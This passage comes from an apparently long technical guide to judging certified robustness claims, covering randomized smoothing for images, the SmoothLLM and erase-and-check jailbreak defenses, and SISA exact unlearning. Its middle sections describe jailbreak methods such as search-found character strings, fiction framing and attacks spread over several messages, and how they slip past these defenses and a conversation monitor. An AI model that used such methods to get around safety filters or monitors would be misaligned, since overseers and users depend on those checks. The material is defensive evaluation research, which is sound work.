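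A user who wants a decision without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a decision took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over the same range, because most of the images the program abstained on with 100 copies were ones the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

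An attacker can cause many more abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the earlier example, a change of 0.6 could lower the correct class's probability to 0.53. The majority is still correct, as the theorem guarantees, but a program that counts 100 votes will almost always abstain. This matters for any system in which abstaining is as harmful as answering wrongly.

### Accuracy on clean images

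Because the ceiling is a multiple of σ, certifying a large radius requires heavy noise, which also hides what is in the image. These are Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results from 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the program classifies correctly and certifies to at least a given radius.

| σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 | Certified at 3 |
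|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros are due to the sampling ceiling. At σ = 0.5, for example, the largest possible certified radius is 1.9, so a summary table in the paper must be mistaken when it pairs the 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%.

Much of the early loss in accuracy came from base classifiers that performed poorly on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reduced it by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were existing public models, so "free" means that no new training was needed. Clean accuracy was 88.6% for the classifier alone, 82.8% after smoothing with σ at 0.25, and 60.0% with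 σ at 1. The loss at the lowest noise level is small by 2019 standards, but it still means about 50% more errors. At high noise levels, the diffusion model sometimes filled in details from the wrong class.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the denoised images that misled it most. The table gives the best certified ImageNet accuracy at each radius, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets.

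| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71% (83%) | 54% (77%) | 30% (60%) | 13% (60%) | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) | 100 |

The rise since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance. The latest increase is less certain, because with 100 images the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 83%.

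Several papers from 2026 try to avoid the computation that sampling requires. *LipNeXt* uses a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If a two-class network of this kind gives an image a score of 0.8 and the decision changes at 0, the image has a certified radius of 0.8. The certificate needs one run, involves no chance, and covers the network itself instead of a smoothed version. However, the network's design has to be restricted. In an ordinary network, ten layers that could each double a distance would give a stretching bound of 1,024, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. LipNeXt models have 1 to 2 billion parameters and raise certified ImageNet accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

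In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use an existing network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and model each class's lists as an ellipsoid. A formula then gives the certified radius, provided there is a bound on how much the network can amplify small changes to an image. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet that is competitive with or better than that of earlier methods, using little computation.

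*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* keeps the noise but calculates its effect from a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, its certified accuracy with one type of noise falls only from 84.3% to 76.1% as the radius grows from 0.5 to 3. The best earlier result with that noise falls from 60.4% to 7.1% over the same range. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so they aren't comparable with the ImageNet figures. A buyer should also check whether the calculation gives a proven lower bound on p or only an estimate, which would make the radius an estimate too.

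### Why some classes lose more than others

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing can shrink a class's decision region, the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that class. They showed that any region of finite size shrinks once σ is large enough.

This happens because the boundary is curved. For an image on a flat boundary, half of the noisy copies land on each side, so smoothing leaves the boundary where it is. If the region is a ball, its surface curves away from the image in every direction, so more than half of the copies land outside and the smoothed classifier assigns the image to the neighbouring class.

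With enough noise, even the centre of the ball changes class. In d dimensions, the noise typically has length σ√d, so most noisy copies of the central image fall outside a ball of radius R once σ√d exceeds R. The centre of a ball of radius 1 changes class at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit into a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region lies inside that ball can't get any certificate once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the resolution.

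Researchers use σ = 1 and still obtain certificates, so some regions must extend beyond the ball. They can because noise pushes pixel values below 0 and above 1, and the network also classifies those inputs. Unbounded regions that are narrow, like a cone, can also shrink by an amount proportional to σ.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the gap between classes widened as the noise grew, even though the base classifiers had trained on images with the same amount of noise:

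| σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% |
| 1 | 21% | 73% |

Cats were the worst class at both the lowest and the highest noise level in this table. Smoothing does not explain the whole gap between classes, since an ordinary classifier without noise scored 78% on its worst class and 96% on its best. The experiment did not measure the shape of the cat region, so using the theorem to explain the results for cats is only a plausible inference.

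Training with noise does help. Without it, accuracy on the worst class was already 0% at σ = 0.12, and more than three-quarters of the classes were at 0% at σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that it pushes the boundaries of compact classes outwards, which partly offsets the shrinking. But the two effects need not cancel exactly, and at high noise levels a compact class can expand so far that it takes over the regions of neighbouring classes.

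The training objective also doesn't match how the smoothed classifier makes predictions. Training minimises the average loss over separate noisy copies, while the smoothed classifier depends on their combined vote. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 70% of the noisy copies and 0.01 on the rest. Its combined vote is correct, but its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 1.46. A second model gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every copy, so its vote is always wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.80. Minimising the loss therefore favours the second model.

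Using more noisy copies of each training image did not solve the problem. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class rose from 46% with one copy to 52% with 25, then fell to 0% with 50.

A common summary statistic, the average certified radius, hides these losses. It counts each wrongly classified test image as zero, so a few very large radii can outweigh many failures. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of images, and each of those gets the largest radius the sampling can certify. With the noise level σ set to 2, its average radius is 0.76, while the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Mohapatra and colleagues never exceeded 0.51. Sun and colleagues also found that training methods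 that raise the average make models consistently less robust on hard images. Accuracy by class at the radius the buyer needs is a better basis for a decision.

### Comparison with uncertified defenses

Researchers test an uncertified defense by attacking it. If the attack fails, they still don't know whether another attack would succeed, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later defeated most such defenses. *Position* describes a cycle in which developers trained models to resist single-step attacks, attackers switched to multi-step attacks, developers responded with defensive distillation, and attackers broke that too.

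A sound certificate covers every change within its radius, including those from an attacker who knows the whole model or uses a method that nobody has invented yet, so it ends the cycle of attacks and defenses for those changes. A computed certificate can still be false, either through the small chance of an unlucky sample or through a software error. Voráček and Hein show that rounding errors can produce false certificates.

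Voráček and Hein single out adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, as the one uncertified defense that seems to work, although many versions of it turned out to be weaker than their developers thought. An adversarially trained model needs to run only once per decision.

The accuracy a certificate guarantees can also be close to the accuracy measured under attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer of a network can take when the input changes. For changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, the guaranteed accuracy was 35.3% and the accuracy under attack was 35.4%, so a better attack could lower accuracy by at most another 0.1 points. But the model's accuracy on clean images was only 48.9%. For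 smaller changes of up to 2/255, a related method called SABR had a clean accuracy of 79.5%, with 62.6% guaranteed and 65.8% under attack.

Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Carlini and colleagues write that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against changes of size 0.5, whereas their smoothed model kept at least 71.1%. That gain is far larger than the 5.8 points of clean accuracy lost to smoothing, but it only helps an owner who expects such attacks. Every owner who uses smoothing loses those points and has to run the model many times for each decision.

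## Check that a certificate's premises fit real attacks

A valid certificate can fail to protect against an attack if the attacker makes a change that the certificate doesn't cover, or if the theorem rests on a false assumption about attacks.

### Image changes outside the certified set

Certificates for images usually measure a change by its Euclidean size, which is a poor guide to what people notice. A slight darkening of a whole picture can look natural even when its Euclidean size is larger than that of a patch of obvious speckle.

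Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this gap in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). They looked for image changes that were larger than the certified radius but still looked natural, and that would make a classifier protected by randomized smoothing choose a wrong label by a wide margin. A wide margin produces a large radius, so the wrong label came with a convincing certificate. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for the altered, mislabelled ones.

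| Images | Noise level σ | Natural | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii than the natural ones. On ImageNet this was not true at the two higher noise levels, although the search there covered only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

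These certificates are all valid. Suppose an image's correct label is certified to a radius of 0.47, and the altered version's wrong label is certified to a radius of 0.65. No image can lie within both radii, because it would need two labels, so the two images must be at least 1.12 apart. The altered image is therefore well outside the first certificate's radius. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a change of size 1.12 spread evenly over them shifts each by only about 5 of the 255 brightness levels.

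The problem extends beyond smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with a form of interval bound propagation and certified for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. On average, nine small networks certified correct labels for 28% of natural images and wrong labels for 33% of altered images.

A certificate can even help an attacker, because it shows that no change within the radius will work, so the attacker can start searching further out. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found minimal changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller. An owner who doesn't need to publish the radius may be better off keeping it private.

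### SmoothLLM's certificate

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce an answer its safety training should prevent. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters, found by automated search, to a harmful request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes to these strings can stop them from working. The attack it studied succeeded 98% of the time on the Vicuna model and 51% on Llama 2, but randomly changing 10% of the string's characters could bring the rate below 1%.

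Their defense, SmoothLLM, uses this fragility in three steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy, and a separate program, the judge, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. The copies vote, with a tie counting as safe, and the user receives one of the answers on the winning side.

The certificate gives the probability that this vote defeats an attack. It assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", which means the attack fails whenever k or more of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise.

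Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which are the attack string, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters in each copy. On average, 10 of the replacements fall within the string, and the probability that at least 6 do is 0.98. If changing 6 characters of the string is enough to make the attack fail (k = 6), each copy has about a 0.98 probability of being safe. With ten copies, the attack gets past the defense only if it succeeds on six or more, and the chance of that is below one in ten million.

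SmoothLLM's formula derives the vote share from k without measuring anything about the actual prompt, whereas randomized smoothing for images counts votes on the actual image. If the premise is false, the formula's result may therefore be far from the true probability. Robey and colleagues call the premise a "simplifying" assumption and defend it with their measurements of fragility. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the certificate with the same premise.

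### A success rate that never reaches zero

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They started from 500 harmful requests and used two kinds of automated attack: GCG, which searches for strings of characters, and PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary language. They then changed more and more characters in the attack text and recorded how often the attack still worked.

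The success rate fell roughly exponentially towards a floor. For GCG on Llama 2, with the changed characters in one continuous block, the fitted curve is

success rate = 0.165 exp(−0.1121k) + 0.0427

This gives 9.7% after 10 changes, 6.0% after 20 and 4.3% after 50. It never falls below 4.27%, so no value of k makes every attack fail. When the changes were scattered instead of in a block, the floor was 1.3%.

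The fact that the success rate levels off above zero is better evidence against the premise than its gradual decline. If every attack string were k-unstable but k differed between strings, the average success rate would also decline gradually, but it would eventually reach zero.

Some of the floor may come from the judge's mistakes. Robey and colleagues found that a model given a heavily altered prompt often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several judges classify this reply as a jailbreak. Such mistakes still violate the theorem's premise, which is defined by the judge's verdicts, but they don't endanger anyone. They are less likely to explain PAIR's higher floor and slower decline, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute to the fact that changing a few letters rarely alters the meaning of a sentence.

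### Replacing certainty with a probability

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the premise with a weaker one. They call an attack string "(k, ε)-unstable" if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the string's characters change. A single copy is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k changes fall within the string.

In the paper's example, an organisation wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time. It uses scattered changes and sets ε to 0.05. The fitted curve for scattered changes, 0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013, first drops below 0.05 at k = 6. For the 240-character prompt above, each copy is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

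One copy therefore just misses the target. With two copies, the attack must succeed on both. The probability of that is at most 0.071² = 0.005, so the defense works at least 99.5% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, which by their formula gives 99.998%. But ten copies take five times as much compute as two, and two already meet the target.

With changes in one block, the curve doesn't fall to 5% until k = 28. SmoothLLM changes only 24 characters at this setting, so the certificate can't be used with this ε.

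These high percentages also require ε to hold for each attack separately, whereas the fitted curve gives an average over many attacks. An average of 5% could arise in two ways:

| Attack prompts | Average success on one altered copy | Success against ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds on 5% of its altered copies | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 20 always succeeds, the rest always fail | 5% | 5% |

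In the second case, voting doesn't help, no matter how many copies there are. An attacker can also try many prompts and keep the ones that survive. An evaluator should therefore run each attack prompt many times and report the distribution of success rates. If none of 300 prompts survives, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts of that kind would.

The new premise is also about known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt the prompt to them, and they say the curve must be refitted for each combination of model and attack. An attack designed to tolerate typing errors would have a different curve. Robey and colleagues built an attack adapted to SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary version, but this shows only that one attempt failed.

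### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. The guarantee covers a program called erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the program rejects the prompt.

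If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the program catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. An evaluator can therefore find the certified detection rate by testing the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. The rate was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. The certificate brings a real gain, because attacks of 20 added tokens got every harmful test prompt past the DistilBERT filter when it was used alone.

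The price depends on where the attacker may insert text. For a prompt of 40 tokens and a limit of 20 inserted tokens, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the inserted tokens may be | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 620 billion |

Even with DistilBERT and a limit of six scattered tokens, checking one prompt took 28 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

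More checks also mean more false alarms. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but without its last two words it looks like the start of a harmful question. If a filter wrongly and independently flagged 0.1% of versions, it would reject 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 46% after 611. Real errors aren't independent, because the versions resemble each other, and the measured false-alarm rates were much lower. For text added at the end, the program passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When the inserted block could be anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as the length limit rose, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% with a limit of 30, but its training had included shortened versions of similar safe prompts, so it might do worse on other kinds of prompts.

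The theorem does not cover safe prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One version checked 30% of them and still caught over 90% of the attacks in a test, but it has no certificate.

### What the defenses cost ordinary users

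In *SmoothLLM*, Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their defense lowers accuracy. When it used 20 copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

To recover the loss, they suggest a variant that returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. They report that the variant was about as robust in tests, but their theorem doesn't cover it. A fragile attack fails on the altered copies, so the vote comes out safe. As they describe the variant, the user then gets the model's answer to the unaltered prompt, the only one in which the attack is still intact.

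*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 11 defenses on open models. The table shows its results for SmoothLLM on GSM8K and on safe prompts that contain alarming words.

| Model | GSM8K, no defense | GSM8K, SmoothLLM | Safe prompts refused, no defense | Safe prompts refused, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 55% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
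| Mistral-7B | 55% | 44% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 80% | 72% | 8.0% | 14.9% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice law questions didn't change in any of the three models. Accuracy on math problems may fall more because changing a single character can turn one number into another. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, all the digits in a problem with six digits stay the same only about 53% of the time. The defense also increased latency and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B.

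Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, compared both certified defenses with a rival method of their own:

| Defense | Extra tokens per query | Extra time, run in sequence | GPT-4 accuracy, four benchmarks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.7% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 4,260 | 2.0 s | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Erase-and-check | about 9,000 | 4.2 s | 69.3% | 3.8% |

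Running the checks in parallel cut the delays to 0.5 and 0.88 seconds. Li and colleagues had an interest in making the alternatives look worse, but the drop in accuracy under SmoothLLM matches what Zhang and colleagues found.

The attack results also show that fragility depends on the model. One attack combines a written prompt with characters found by random search. SmoothLLM reduced its success rate from 90% to 0% on Llama 2, but only from 78% to 56% on GPT-4.

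### Attacks written in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks work without adding odd characters, for example by presenting the request as fiction or spreading it over several harmless-looking messages. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses against such attacks on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before examining the data, they wrote down each defense's premise and predicted what the results would look like if it were false.

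Without a defense, four of the models refused all 100 single-message attacks, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. With SmoothLLM, Phi-4 complied with 38 and Granite with 49. These rates are far above the 1% that Robey and colleagues reported for attack strings found by search. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this, since changing a few letters doesn't alter what a story is about.

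The evidence that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe is weaker. The rise in successful attacks has a p-value of 0.03, but it was the largest of 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for that. Erase-and-check also appeared to raise the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-R1, from 0% to 11%. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it can't make a model answer one it would have refused. That rise is also too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the runs. Such a difference could also explain the rise on Phi-4.

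Erase-and-check failed for a different reason than SmoothLLM did. Its theorem remains true, but these attacks lie outside the certified set because deleting the end of the prompt does not leave a plain harmful request. The average success rate was 13.16% whether the program erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and in every case the filter classified all versions of a prompt the same way.

The audit also covered a monitor for whole conversations. It used CUSUM, a statistical rule that adds up evidence from each message and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM is provably among the fastest ways to detect a change, provided that the evidence tends to rise once an attack begins. The evidence didn't tend to rise when the attack was spread over four polite messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised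 an alarm in 12% of those and in 15% of the others, although some of the others may have been failed attacks, for which an alarm would be reasonable. The monitor's developers reported that it was 93% successful, but they didn't specify a rule for adding up the evidence. Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM, so the poor result applies to their version.

All these attacks used prompts already in circulation, and nobody had adapted them to the defenses. An attacker who knew which defense was in place could probably do better.

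## Check what exact unlearning is exact about

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data. Deleting a record from the database isn't enough if a model has already trained on it, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Exact unlearning addresses this, but its proof only compares the updated model with a retrained one, so the proof's value depends on which retrained model is used for the comparison.

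### Equality with a retrained model

Training involves chance, since the software starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two runs on the same data produce two different models, so a training method defines a distribution over models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use this to define exact unlearning. Let M be the training method, U the unlearning procedure, D a dataset and u one more record. For every set W of possible models, they require

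Pr[U(M(D + u), u) is in W] = Pr[M(D) is in W]

Exact unlearning requires that training on everything and then unlearning u give the same distribution of models as training without u. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023) explains that some researchers require equal weights and others only equal outputs, which is a weaker condition.

Approximate unlearning doesn't guarantee this equality. According to Thudi, Jia and colleagues, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, such methods save computation by estimating the weights that retraining would have produced. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model, but it isn't a substitute for exact unlearning. A record keeps some influence unless the limit is zero, and at zero the model can't learn anything.

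Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting one model's weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore treat the training procedure as the evidence and suggest that regulators audit the code.

The same method M appears on both sides of the equation, so a method that returns the same useless model whatever its data would satisfy the definition. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore list accuracy as a separate goal.

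### How SISA works

Their own method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With a million records, 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, it works as follows:

1. The software assigns the records at random to 20 shards of 50,000, and divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000.
2. It trains one model per shard, beginning with the first slice. It saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current state), adds the second slice, continues training on both, saves again, and so on through the shard.
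3. The 20 models exchange no information during training.
4. To answer a query, every model makes a prediction and the most common prediction wins.

Suppose someone asks the company to delete a record in slice 30 of shard 7. The software reloads the checkpoint it saved after slice 29 of that shard and retrains from there without the record. It leaves the other 19 models alone.

The proof is that the other 19 models and the reloaded checkpoint were never trained on the record, and the remaining training steps are the ones the software would have taken if the record had never existed. The proof assumes that the record didn't affect where other records were placed, and that people choose what to delete without first studying the published model.

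One deletion requires retraining on a single shard, which is a twentieth of the data. Starting from a checkpoint saves a third of that work on average, so a deletion takes about a thirtieth as much computation as full retraining.

### The cost before anyone deletes anything

SISA's proof shows that the updated ensemble matches an ensemble retrained without the record. It doesn't compare the ensemble with the single model the company would have trained if it hadn't planned for deletions. Any gap between the two exists from the first day, even if no one ever asks for a deletion.

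Bourtoule and colleagues measured the gap with 20 shards and 50 slices. The last column is the dataset's size divided by the number of classes, then by the number of shards.

| Task | Accuracy lost | Speed-up over full retraining | Records per class in each shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | under 2 points | 4.63 times, for 8 deletions | 6,250 |
| SVHN (photographs of digits) | under 2 points | 2.45 times, for 18 deletions | 3,024 |
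| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 19.45 points | 1.36 times, for 39 deletions | 64 |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. A single model scored 92.87%. The loss is so large because each model in the ensemble learns from only about 64 photographs of each class. Simple tasks have the same problem when the shards get small enough. With more than 20 shards, accuracy on these tasks fell by more than 5 points.

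Bourtoule and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes, which cut the average top-5 loss on ImageNet from 16.14 to 11.77 points. SISA also beat the simplest low-compute alternative, training one model on only one shard of the data.

Starting from a pretrained model helps more. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With ten shards, the ensemble's top-5 accuracy was less than 1 point below that of a single adapted model, and its accuracy on the first guess was about 4 points lower. But the proof then covers only the CIFAR-100 images. Deleting an ImageNet photograph would require retraining the network that all ten models started from.

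Running an ensemble also takes more computation, because every query goes to all the models. An ensemble of 20 needs 20 times as much computation per answer as one model of the same size.

### Why the speed advantage runs out

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed advantage disappears once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards. Suppose that K randomly chosen deletions arrive together and there are S shards. A given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of shards to retrain is S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). For 20 shards this gives:

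| Deletions in one batch | Shards touched, on average | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Twenty deletions leave about seven shards untouched because some shards receive two or more. At an average of three deletions per shard, close to 5% of shards (e^(−3)) are untouched, however many shards there are. Checkpoints also help less as deletions accumulate, because retraining has to start from the earliest slice that lost a record.

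This limit applies to deletions made in a batch. If a company must act on every request immediately, SISA needs at most a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining for each one. Sixty requests handled one at a time would take up to three full retrainings' worth of computation with SISA and 60 without it. But a company that is allowed to wait could collect all 60 requests and retrain a single model once, with no ensemble and no loss of accuracy.

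The formula depends on the number of deletions, not their share of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that the limit matters little because in practice people ask for the deletion of only about one record in a million. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would have 1,000 deletions, enough to touch all 20 shards. A dataset of that size could support more shards, and if it had 1,000, those deletions would touch 63% of them.

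The savings also depend on what people delete. A random split spreads each class over all the shards, so if a company has to remove a whole class, such as every image of one product, every shard needs retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) gives each class its own slice within a shard, so retraining can start at that slice instead of the first.

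A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can put those people's records in a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this on SVHN with three countries that had different deletion rates. Grouping the records reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. *MobText-SISA*, which applies SISA to records of people's movements, warns that an ensemble can do worse than a single model when the shards' data differ markedly, even if each shard has the same mix of classes.

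Grouping records can also weaken the proof. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an algorithm sorts records into clusters, removing one record may change the clusters, and the company would have to run everything again. The same reasoning applies to the grouping by deletion rate, where the algorithm sorts records by their probability of deletion and starts a new shard whenever the current one reaches a limit. Without the deleted record, later shards might have begun at different places. Retraining one shard then matches an ensemble that keeps the old boundaries, which may not be the ensemble the company would have built from the remaining data.

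*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the isolation between shards so that a model can learn from related shards. Its supplement reports margins over SISA as high as 10–30% with 64 or more shards. However, one deletion can then affect several models.

### Who bears the loss of accuracy

Even if the average loss is 2 points, the loss for some groups may be much larger. Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, conclude that SISA hurts performance on minority classes, which have few training examples.

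Suppose a class has 40 examples and the company splits its data at random into 20 shards, training one model on each. Each model sees two of the examples on average, and the chance that a given model sees none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. We would expect two or three of the 20 models to see no examples of the class, whereas a single model trained on all the data would learn from all 40.

Voting can then widen the gap. Suppose 21 models choose between two classes and make independent errors. If each model recognises the rare class 40% of the time and the common class 90% of the time, a majority vote recognises the rare class only 17% of the time and the common class almost always. Real models make similar errors, which would weaken the effect, but the vote still favours classes that most of the models have already learned well.

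Effects on groups of people are less consistent. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared SISA with ordinary retraining and with an approximate method. They used a small neural network and three datasets: Adult, for predicting income (48,842 people); Bank, for predicting whether a client will open a deposit (45,211); and COMPAS, for predicting reoffending (7,215). They varied the number of shards from 5 to 20 and measured fairness between groups defined by sex, race or age in four ways.

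Before any deletions, SISA made some fairness scores better and others worse, with no overall pattern. Accuracy fell by less than 10% on Adult and Bank and did not visibly change on COMPAS. Deleting 1% to 20% of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness.

The researchers then deleted half of one group's records, for example half of the women's. They tested five combinations of dataset and group, deleting once from the advantaged side and once from the disadvantaged side. In nine of the ten cases, SISA had the best score for disparate impact, which compares how often the two groups receive the favourable prediction.

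That result applies to a version of SISA that places the people likely to request deletion in the same shards. The company would have to know which group will leave and sort people by sex, race or age before training. The voting rule may explain the improvement. When a group loses half of its records, it has less influence on a single model, but the models trained on its shards still count in the vote. Disparate impact is also a narrow measure, since a classifier that ignored its input would get a perfect score.

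Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023), in *FairSISA*, found that SISA could make language models less fair. They trained two small models, BERT and DistilGPT2, to recognise toxic posts in a set of 20,000 from Twitter and Gab, using one, three, five or seven shards. Accuracy fell as the number of shards rose. They measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires that posts that mention a sensitive topic have the same rate of correct detections, and the same rate of false alarms, as posts that don't. The fairness scores varied widely with the number of shards. BERT was consistently less fair on posts about religion with three shards than with one.

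They also adjusted the predictions afterwards to make the error rates more equal. Adjusting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Another of their methods is provably the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds, but it needs 2^(S+1) variables for S shards, which is 256 for seven shards and about two million for 20. If the company fits the adjustment to its users' data, it must refit the adjustment after a deletion, or the deleted records will still influence the answers.

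### Exact unlearning for language models

A developer first pretrains a large language model on an enormous collection of text. Someone then fine-tunes it for a particular purpose by training it further on a smaller set. Exact unlearning methods have made progress with the fine-tuning stage.

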